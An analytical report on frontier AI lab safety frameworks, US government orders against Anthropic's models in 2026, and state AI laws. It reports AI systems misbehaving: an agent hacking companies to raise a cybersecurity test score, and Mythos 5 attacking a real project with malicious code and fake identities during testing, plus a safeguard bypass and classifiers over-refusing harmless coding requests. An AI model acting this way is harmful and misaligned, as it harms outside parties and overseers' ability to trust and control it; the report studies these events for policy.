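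The criticism returned when Anthropic went public. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* describes a statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 18 November 2026, the day before the shares began trading. The signatories, who included two Nobel laureates and co-founders of the AI companies Hugging Face and xAI, accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, so the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement about pauses.

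The Center for AI Safety also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. If true, this weakens the company's explanation, because Anthropic would have contributed to the climate it complained about. Its chief executive has since proposed a federal framework that would include mandatory risk assessment, outside testing and limits on the pace of development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

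Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3 but became more favourable as they studied it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. They reasoned that it would fall behind if it honoured its promise to pause, and that if it used the escape clause instead, it would be tempted to claim it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and disclose more.

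Williams and Freund also identified a loss, because a pause would have shown the world that a leading lab considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledged unacceptable risk but defended releasing the model would probably cause less alarm. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval for releasing models above some level of capability.

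Labs have continued to pause without firmly promising to. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped training models after an AI system broke into Hugging Face and another company to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Amodei also said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*.

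The two training pauses came after something had visibly gone wrong. Labs wrote their pause commitments to take effect earlier, based on test results alone. A lab is much less certain to stop for a danger that nobody outside it could see.

### How other labs tie their safeguards to rivals

Other labs also had clauses that depended on what competitors did. The table compares Anthropic's two clauses with the wording that three other companies published in early 2025.

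| Company and version | Condition | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | May not adopt some of the framework's protections itself |
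| Meta (February 2025) | A model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Must stop development |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own safeguards, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3 (from February 2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Must delay highly capable models as needed to meet a higher standard |

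OpenAI has the narrowest exception allowing a lab to relax its commitments. The company must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it may not make an adjustment that meaningfully increases the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's wording was much looser. It described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them, and it made its own adoption depend partly on what others did. Anthropic took nearly the same position a year later but gave more detail about what it would do alone.

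Meta's 2025 framework did not mention careless rivals in this way. But a model hardly enables an attack "uniquely" if a competitor's model already enables it, so Meta's obligation to stop could also shrink as rivals release more dangerous systems.

Each of these companies decides for itself whether the condition holds. To do so, it would often have to judge a rival's unreleased models and private security measures, about which it knows little. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it expects to lack the information in many cases and to rely on its best judgement. When unsure, a lab that must confirm a rival's carelessness before relaxing its safeguards will tend to keep them, while a lab that must confirm its rivals' good behaviour before tightening its safeguards will tend not to tighten them.

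The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, in which seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, noted that frameworks grew fuller as legal deadlines approached. This suggests that labs were adding detail where they expected a law to apply. In the same period, Anthropic gave up a promise that no American law required. The institute is not a neutral judge of pause commitments, since it organised the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

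### Do the dates fit a political cause?

Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, while the Biden order and its reporting duty were still in force. At least one lab had therefore made its safeguards depend on rivals before the federal reversal. California's governor had vetoed S.B. 1047 a few weeks earlier, and labs may have concluded that a strict law was not coming soon. Anthropic gave no reason for broadening the clause and did not mention it in its list of the version's notable changes.

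Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all published their texts within three months of President Trump revoking the Biden order on 20 January 2025, but it is unclear from the dates whether they were responding to the revocation. Google DeepMind and Meta were publishing in time for the Paris summit, whose date had been fixed well before. Competition also intensified on the day of the revocation, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that came close to the best American ones.

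Anthropic's next actions do not fit well with the idea that the reversal made labs cut back. In May 2025, four months after the revocation, it activated the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised. That same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the people it had to guard against. It gave a technical reason, which was that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by such people. The timing suggests that labs face pressure to weaken a promise when keeping it is about to become burdensome, whatever the government is doing.

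Version 3 fits this pattern too. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Crossing it would not have forced a pause, because the required security was already in place and Anthropic had begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. The demanding requirements came at the next threshold. When it announced version 3, Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching those higher levels.

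When Anthropic made its change in February, federal policy had been unfriendly to new AI safety rules for more than a year. The government's most erratic decisions came later, so they cannot have caused the change. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the administration had spent the previous two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models, with few rules for doing so. Besides suspending Anthropic's models, officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

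The Pentagon dispute is a closer match. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, on the day Anthropic published version 3, the defence secretary gave it a deadline for relaxing its limits on military use. However, the company's archive dates an early Roadmap goal to 19 February, so it had settled at least part of the new policy before the deadline. The dispute had been building for some time and may have influenced the company's mood, but Anthropic's explanation does not mention it.

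### Unpredictable policy, or predictably permissive policy?

The four companies were subject to the same federal government, yet their clauses appeared over sixteen months and left them with different obligations. In December 2025, almost a year after the revocation, METR found that most frameworks contained conditions for halting development. This suggests that federal policy was not enough by itself to make a lab drop its pause commitment, though it may have influenced some labs more than others. Anthropic may have been unusually sensitive to it, because its original plan relied on governments to join in by the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary.

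The reasons labs gave also suggest that unpredictable policy was not the cause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind cited what other developers might do, while Anthropic cited rivals, ambiguous tests, difficult safeguards and too little government action. Stated reasons deserve some suspicion, especially when a company blames politicians for its own decision. But Anthropic did not complain about erratic rules, though it could have blamed politicians for those as easily as for a lack of rules.

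Predictably permissive government policy explains Anthropic's version 3 rewrite better than unpredictable policy does. Suppose the US government had announced in January 2025 that it would not regulate catastrophic AI risks for ten years, and everyone had believed it. Every reason Anthropic gave for version 3 would have been at least as strong. Its tests would have been no clearer, it still could not have achieved the strongest security alone, and its rivals would have been just as free to continue while it paused. It would also have known that no federal law was coming to restrain them.

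Competition explains a good deal on its own. Nearly all the clauses refer to rivals, and labs would face competitive pressure even under a government that was neither hostile nor erratic. Competition does not explain as easily why labs made stricter promises in 2023, when they were already competing. They probably did so because the promises required little of them then, as the models that would trigger the most demanding safeguards were several generations away. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two thresholds for automated research.

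Government policy probably still contributed by leaving that competition unrestrained. A law binding every serious American lab would have removed part of Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise, but not all of it, because the law wouldn't have covered Chinese developers. The public record doesn't show how much policy contributed. Karnofsky denies that any new realisation about regulation prompted the rewrite, but politics features prominently in the company's announcement.

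Unpredictability may have played a smaller part that does not show in these documents. A lab that had seen one federal duty disappear might reasonably have doubted that the next would last long enough to restrain its rivals. The revocation of the Biden order was also one of the steps that made federal policy permissive. But in February 2026 labs had good reason to expect no general federal safety law soon. They had much less warning that, within four months, the same administration would use its existing powers to take Anthropic's best models off the market.

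## Did the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models discourage openness about risk?

On 2 June 2026 the US government invited labs to share their new models voluntarily, and ten days later it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Critics fear that other labs learned from this to say less about the dangers they find. There has been only limited public evidence of that since then. Anthropic kept publishing damaging findings about its own models and said more about its safeguards than before. British government testers lost access to an important model for a time, but mainly because the White House requested it.

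### What the 2 June executive order told labs

The White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed version allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the review's designers must consult.

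The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A lab can ask whether its model counts, and officials may share their assessments with it, but the public never sees the threshold.

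Labs could reasonably take comfort from a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. But the clause limits only that section. Another provision preserves every department's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to approved organisations that defend computer systems, through Project Glasswing. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private groups had helped to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak,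 a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic said publicly at launch that someone probably would find one eventually.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way to get Fable to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Just Security cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail, and officials had described their evidence only verbally.

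The government's side comes mostly from anonymous officials. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The same official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The administration also feared that military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia would misuse advanced models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

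If a bypass really gave anyone access to exceptional hacking abilities, officials could not have waited months for a public consultation, and explaining the weakness might have helped attackers.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI*.

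The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the directive most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce fairly often sends such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but it had never used one so broadly.

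### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Commerce let a small group of American organisations use Mythos again. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to customers whom the government approved one by one, according to Khaleej Times' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", but that officials were doing a good job overall in a very difficult situation.

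Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan reports that in a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to find and fix security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

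By then Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard against Amazon's technique, and the government had had over two weeks to strengthen its own systems. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell which of these persuaded Commerce. Fortune (2026) reported Lutnick's public explanation, that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, but this does little to clarify the matter. Another lab that wanted to avoid the same treatment would have to guess what Commerce would accept.

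### How such an order could discourage disclosure

The fear is that the order will discourage labs from reporting dangers they find in their models. A report could make officials more likely to act against the lab's model, while a rival that tested less thoroughly or disclosed less keeps selling its product. Because the government has published no threshold for acting, a lab cannot tell which findings are safe to report.

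Suppose a lab gains 5 units of benefit from publishing a weakness, through better fixes and greater trust, and would lose 100 units in a suspension. It will publish only if that raises the chance of a suspension by less than five percentage points. If the weakness is clearly below a published threshold for suspension, publishing does not raise the chance, so the lab publishes. If there is no threshold and the lab thinks any report would raise the chance by ten points, it publishes nothing, even about weaknesses that officials would have ignored.

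A public threshold does not encourage labs to disclose serious findings, though. A lab that knows a finding will lead to a suspension has more reason to hide it than a lab that is unsure. Unpredictable rules therefore discourage labs from reporting minor problems, while clear, strict rules can discourage them from reporting major ones, unless officials would find out anyway. Karnofsky saw a similar difficulty in Anthropic's old safety framework, under which the company would have faced severe consequences for declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold.

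The Atlantic Council is worried about the same incentive. Labs already give their models to CAISI, the government's testing body, under agreements. The think tank warns that companies might stop sharing if CAISI's findings could trigger enforcement. It therefore says officials should not base the decision to review a model on what firms volunteer.

The events of June only partly fit this account. Amazon found the bypass and someone there told the White House, so Anthropic could have received the order even if it had published nothing about its own tests. A lab that sells a model to millions of people cannot stop outsiders from probing it. If anything, the episode gives labs a reason to find weaknesses before other companies do.

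Anthropic's earlier warnings may have mattered more. Two days before the directive, Amodei had called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat that frontier models pose to national security. Some people think the government punished Anthropic for raising the alarm, while critics such as LeCun and Thierer think the company invited government control. The two groups disagree about whether it would do any harm if labs gave fewer warnings. If the warnings were exaggerated, as LeCun believes, giving fewer of them would do little harm.

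We find it hard to agree with him about this model, partly because of how it behaved in a British test that July, which we describe below. Officials also seem to have formed their own view of the danger. On the day the controls ended, the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had asked for government control, as LeCun and Thierer point out, but of a different kind from the June order. Amodei wanted compulsory testing by outside organisations. Even in its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

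It is also unclear whether OpenAI gained much by saying less about its models, if it did say less. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said it could find the same flaws as Fable. Such unequal treatment would discourage a lab from being open. But two weeks later OpenAI had to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI still fared better than Anthropic, since limiting a launch is less disruptive than withdrawing a product customers already depend on, but it did not escape government control.

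Other labs could draw different lessons from these events. If the anonymous officials are right, Anthropic's mistake was to refuse a private request, and the lesson is to agree next time. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the government was motivated by safety or by dislike of Anthropic. If so, a lab might mostly try to stay on good terms with the White House. Because the order was unexplained, labs have little reason to prefer one lesson over another, and only some of those lessons involve saying less about risk.

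### The Pentagon's penalty for a usage limit

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and that dispute is a clearer case of the government penalising a lab for keeping a safety commitment. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. (Just Security dates the designation to February 2026 and the Atlantic Council to March.)

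The courts have disagreed about whether the government may do this. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

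By then the administration had made a similar position general policy. On 5 June, three days after the executive order, it released *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). National security agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system their staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The rule covers subcontractors too. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report it to the White House within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as using lucrative contracts with built-in penalties to gain leverage over firms whose technology the government cannot build itself.

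The government has an understandable reason for the rule, since no army wants a supplier to be able to switch off its equipment during a war. But a lab's power to change or withdraw a model is also a safety measure. In version 2 of its policy, for example, Anthropic promised to withdraw a model from users if the model's safeguards fell short. Under the memorandum, a lab that discovered a dangerous fault in a model the military was using could not fix or remove the model on its own authority.

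Little of this pressure comes from unpredictability. Once the memorandum was published, any lab could see that usage limits might lose it government business, and the pressure would last longer if the next administration kept the policy. The directive a week later did make the government's overall position harder to follow. Just Security points out that the directive forced Anthropic to cut off allied governments, which the memorandum says no vendor should be able to do to the United States. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, had called the memorandum itself a "study in conflicting impulses".

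### Did labs disclose less afterwards?

Reports of labs' models misbehaving continued after the June order, whereas one would expect fewer if labs had become more secretive. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the AISI, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic both published analyses, which Kumari describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point, Mythos launched the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic noted that the safeguards it uses for general releases had been off.

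Anthropic's release of that figure suggests that it had not resolved to withhold everything officials could use against it, especially since the government had restricted the model four months earlier. However, the institute ran the test and could have reported the attack without Anthropic, which weakens this evidence. Labs were also under new pressure to report by then, because President Trump's AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The analysis of a separate Mythos incident that Anthropic published in September is better evidence that it was still willing to disclose, because it came before that announcement.

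Anthropic also said more about Fable's safeguards after the model returned. It published a detailed list of the cyber activities they should block and those they should allow, and invited outside researchers to submit new bypasses through a public programme. It also began working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is.

The draft scale runs from 0 to 4. An assessor scores a bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The scores add up to a minimum rating, which the assessor can raise but not lower. If a bypass adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops there and the rating is 0. Amazon's technique would presumably have been rated 0, based on Anthropic's account of it.

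The scale would give officials and labs a shared vocabulary, which they lacked in June. But the proposal favours Anthropic's side of the argument, and it has the same weakness as the clauses in labs' frameworks that depend on what competitors do. Since "existing tools" include other companies' models, a bypass gets a lower rating whenever a rival releases a capable model with poor safeguards. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that lets a model discover a famous software flaw from 2021, which would have rated highly at the time but would rate 0 today because any scanner can now detect the flaw. The lower rating seems right when defenders can easily find and fix the flaw, but it is less reassuring if the rating fell because attackers gained a second dangerous model.

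Labs probably tell the US government more than they did before the order. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant bypasses, and its reports on malicious users before it publishes them. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. The public sees little of this information, so labs could become more open with officials while telling everyone else no more than before, or less.

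A change in openness would be hardest to detect in system cards, the technical reports that labs publish with new models. A lab could leave out a test result or describe it more vaguely, and few readers would notice. Nobody seems to have published a good comparison of each lab's system cards from before and after June. Such a comparison would have to allow for differences between the models and separate the order's effect from the effects of commercial pressure and the state laws that require labs to publish safety information.

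Labs sometimes hide things for reasons unrelated to government. When Fable launched, users could not see its safeguards on the development of frontier AI models. Two days before the directive, under pressure from researchers and customers, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible.

### Why Britain did not get Mythos 5.1

The clearest loss of openness came on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AISI access, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not explain why, and UK officials feared that American labs were turning protectionist, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped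 UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

A likely explanation emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that Anthropic's announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

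Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that it left the institute out because of the request. Another possible reason is that the agreement that ended the June order had confined Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Either way, the decision appears to have come from the government's restrictions on sharing. Anthropic does not seem to have feared what British testers might find, particularly since the institute had tested Mythos 5 in July and Anthropic later published its own account of the result.

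The June order may still have made Anthropic more willing to comply with the later request, which had no obvious legal force. A lab that had lost its best models for nearly three weeks after reportedly turning down an informal request would think carefully before refusing another. We cannot test this, and a lab without that history might also have agreed.

The damage seems to have been limited. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American labs could again share models with the institute before release. But a model too powerful for public release may have gone without one of its most experienced outside testers for about six weeks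 after its launch. That would have been a real loss of scrutiny, because the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before June.

### Tighter safeguards and more refused requests

The order also led Anthropic to add a safeguard. Fable relies partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this safety margin makes it less likely that a harmful one gets through. The company had already given Fable a much larger margin than any earlier model, and users had complained about wrongly refused requests before the order.

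During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. But it also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how many more, but promised to reduce the errors over time.

The safety benefit may have been small. Anthropic says that the technique had only let users do routine defensive work, and that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Blocking a wider range of requests might still stop a more dangerous one that resembles the request Amazon found. But the people most likely to be blocked are programmers trying to fix their own software, and if they switch to less careful models, some of the benefit is lost.

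This is roughly what Calfee and Craswell's theory of vague standards predicts when the penalty is large and extra care can reduce it. Anthropic blocked something it considered harmless because this helped it get its product back. A lab preparing its next launch might likewise set its classifiers to refuse more than it thinks necessary. This would make it more cautious, at least in the areas that officials watch. The June order concerned cyber abilities and gave labs no particular reason to do more about biological weapons or models that escape human control.

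### Criteria, written findings and expiry dates

The Atlantic Council proposes three changes to make such orders more predictable. First, the Commerce Department should publish criteria for restricting a model that is already on sale, and Congress should then write them into law. The criteria should cover which abilities trigger a review, what separates a fixable bug from a national emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The think tank hoped the government would include them in the review framework due by 1 August, but the White House kept that framework secret.

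Its second proposal is to divide the work between agencies. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls could restrict a model only after CAISI had issued a written finding. CAISI currently has no power to restrict models. The Atlantic Council describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director, so it would need to grow before taking on this role.

Finally, the government would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before ordering a company to suspend public access to a model. The relevant committees of Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

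The written finding would probably have made the most difference in June. Anthropic could have contested the claim that Amazon's technique was dangerous, and other labs would have learned what to avoid. The expiry date would not have ended the order sooner, since Commerce lifted it after 18 days, but it might have weakened the government's negotiating position. The requirement of *ongoing* harm seems too strict for the gravest risks. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, officials should be able to act before the harm begins.

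None of these changes would fully remove the incentive to hide serious findings. If a lab knows exactly which result will trigger a suspension, it can avoid running tests that might produce that result. The Atlantic Council's advice not to base reviews on voluntary disclosures deals with part of this problem, but officials would then need another source of information. The most obvious is compulsory testing of every frontier lab, which would leave a lab with little to gain by staying quiet. When Fable returned, Anthropic asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

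## Do laws that enforce labs' own frameworks make commitments firmer?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier labs to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The EU imposes similar duties, and New York will do so from January 2027. A lab that breaks its framework can now also be breaking the law, which gives it a new reason to comply. But labs still write their own frameworks, and fines for broken commitments give them a reason to commit to less. The first year of these laws offers some evidence of both effects.

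### From S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53

California's first attempt, S.B. 1047, was stricter. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, created new liability for harm from AI, and made cloud computing companies check who their customers were, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. It would also have set up a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a solution based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

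Newsom then commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that emphasised transparency. S.B. 53 took the same approach, and legislators softened it before it passed. According to a second California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept labs' assessments of the models they use internally out of public view. The amendments also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they actually cause harm, which mattered a good deal in July 2026.

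### What S.B. 53 requires

Most of the law applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it tests for and limits catastrophic risk, protects its model weights, responds to incidents and manages models that only its own staff use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

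The law requires a company to follow the framework it has written, but sets no standard for the tests or protections in it. The company can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A lab could therefore work under a weaker version for up to a month before outsiders see it.

With each new model, labs must also publish the results of their risk assessments and explain what part outside evaluators played. They must send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a lab's failure to follow its own framework.

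Nobody routinely checks whether labs comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a breach to the attorney general, so whistleblowers may be more useful than they sound.

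The table compares S.B. 53 with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Most of it comes from *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff by Kodama and Chen (2026). The New York and EU penalties come from the laws themselves.

| | S.B. 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | Assess and limit risks, meet a minimum security goal, and use outside evaluators for most new models |
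| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Signatories' duties since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
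| Who checks | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European AI Office |

The Code explains how a company can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds every company with a sufficiently large model on the European market. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies.

The Code also sets minimum standards that California's law lacks. A signatory's security goal must cover non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. A lab that dropped insiders from its goal would breach the Code, but under S.B. 53 it could make the same change by publishing a justification.

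### Why enforcement can weaken a promise

A fine of $1 million is small for these companies. Gallagher reported in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, which means it took in $1 million in less than half an hour. But the attorney general could allege several violations at once, and a finding that a lab had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

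Suppose keeping a promise would delay a model and cost a lab $10 million. Even if the lab were certain to be fined, a $1 million fine would not be enough to make it keep the promise. A $10 million fine, the maximum in the earlier draft, would make breaking the promise as expensive as keeping it. But under either fine, the lab could publish a new framework without the promise and accept some criticism. A higher fine would therefore lead labs to rewrite more promises as well as keep more of them, and it would give cautious lawyers a good reason to leave promises out of the first version.

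Specific promises are also the easiest to enforce, because violations are easier to spot. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Critics could spot the discrepancy because the promise contained a number. S.B. 53 was not yet law, but a lab's lawyers could easily conclude from a case like this that publishing numerical limits is risky.

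Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that nothing in S.B. 53 stops a company from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks. No leading lab has gone that far, presumably because customers, staff and officials would object. The Future of Life Institute noted that frameworks grew fuller as legal deadlines approached, but a framework can cover more subjects in more words and still commit the lab to less. Zhu's study of revisions doesn't settle whether the laws made commitments firmer, because it doesn't establish why companies made the changes.

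The ban on misleading statements might discourage openness in a similar way. Commenters on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, argued that a lab can avoid the risk of making a false statement by saying nothing about catastrophic risk. Others replied that labs can't stay completely silent, because the law obliges them to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. These documents limit how much a lab can hide, but the requirement doesn't cover interviews and blog posts, where executives have often been franker about the dangers.

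Some people see the lack of prescribed standards as a strength. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's argument that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define best practices. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards but doesn't think the regulated companies should either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision, so companies aren't audited against rules they wrote themselves.

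### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic supported S.B. 53 and already had a detailed safety policy, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate document for compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks labs' safety policies, calls the new document significantly thinner than the existing policy. She reports that it sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the framework to be easy to follow.

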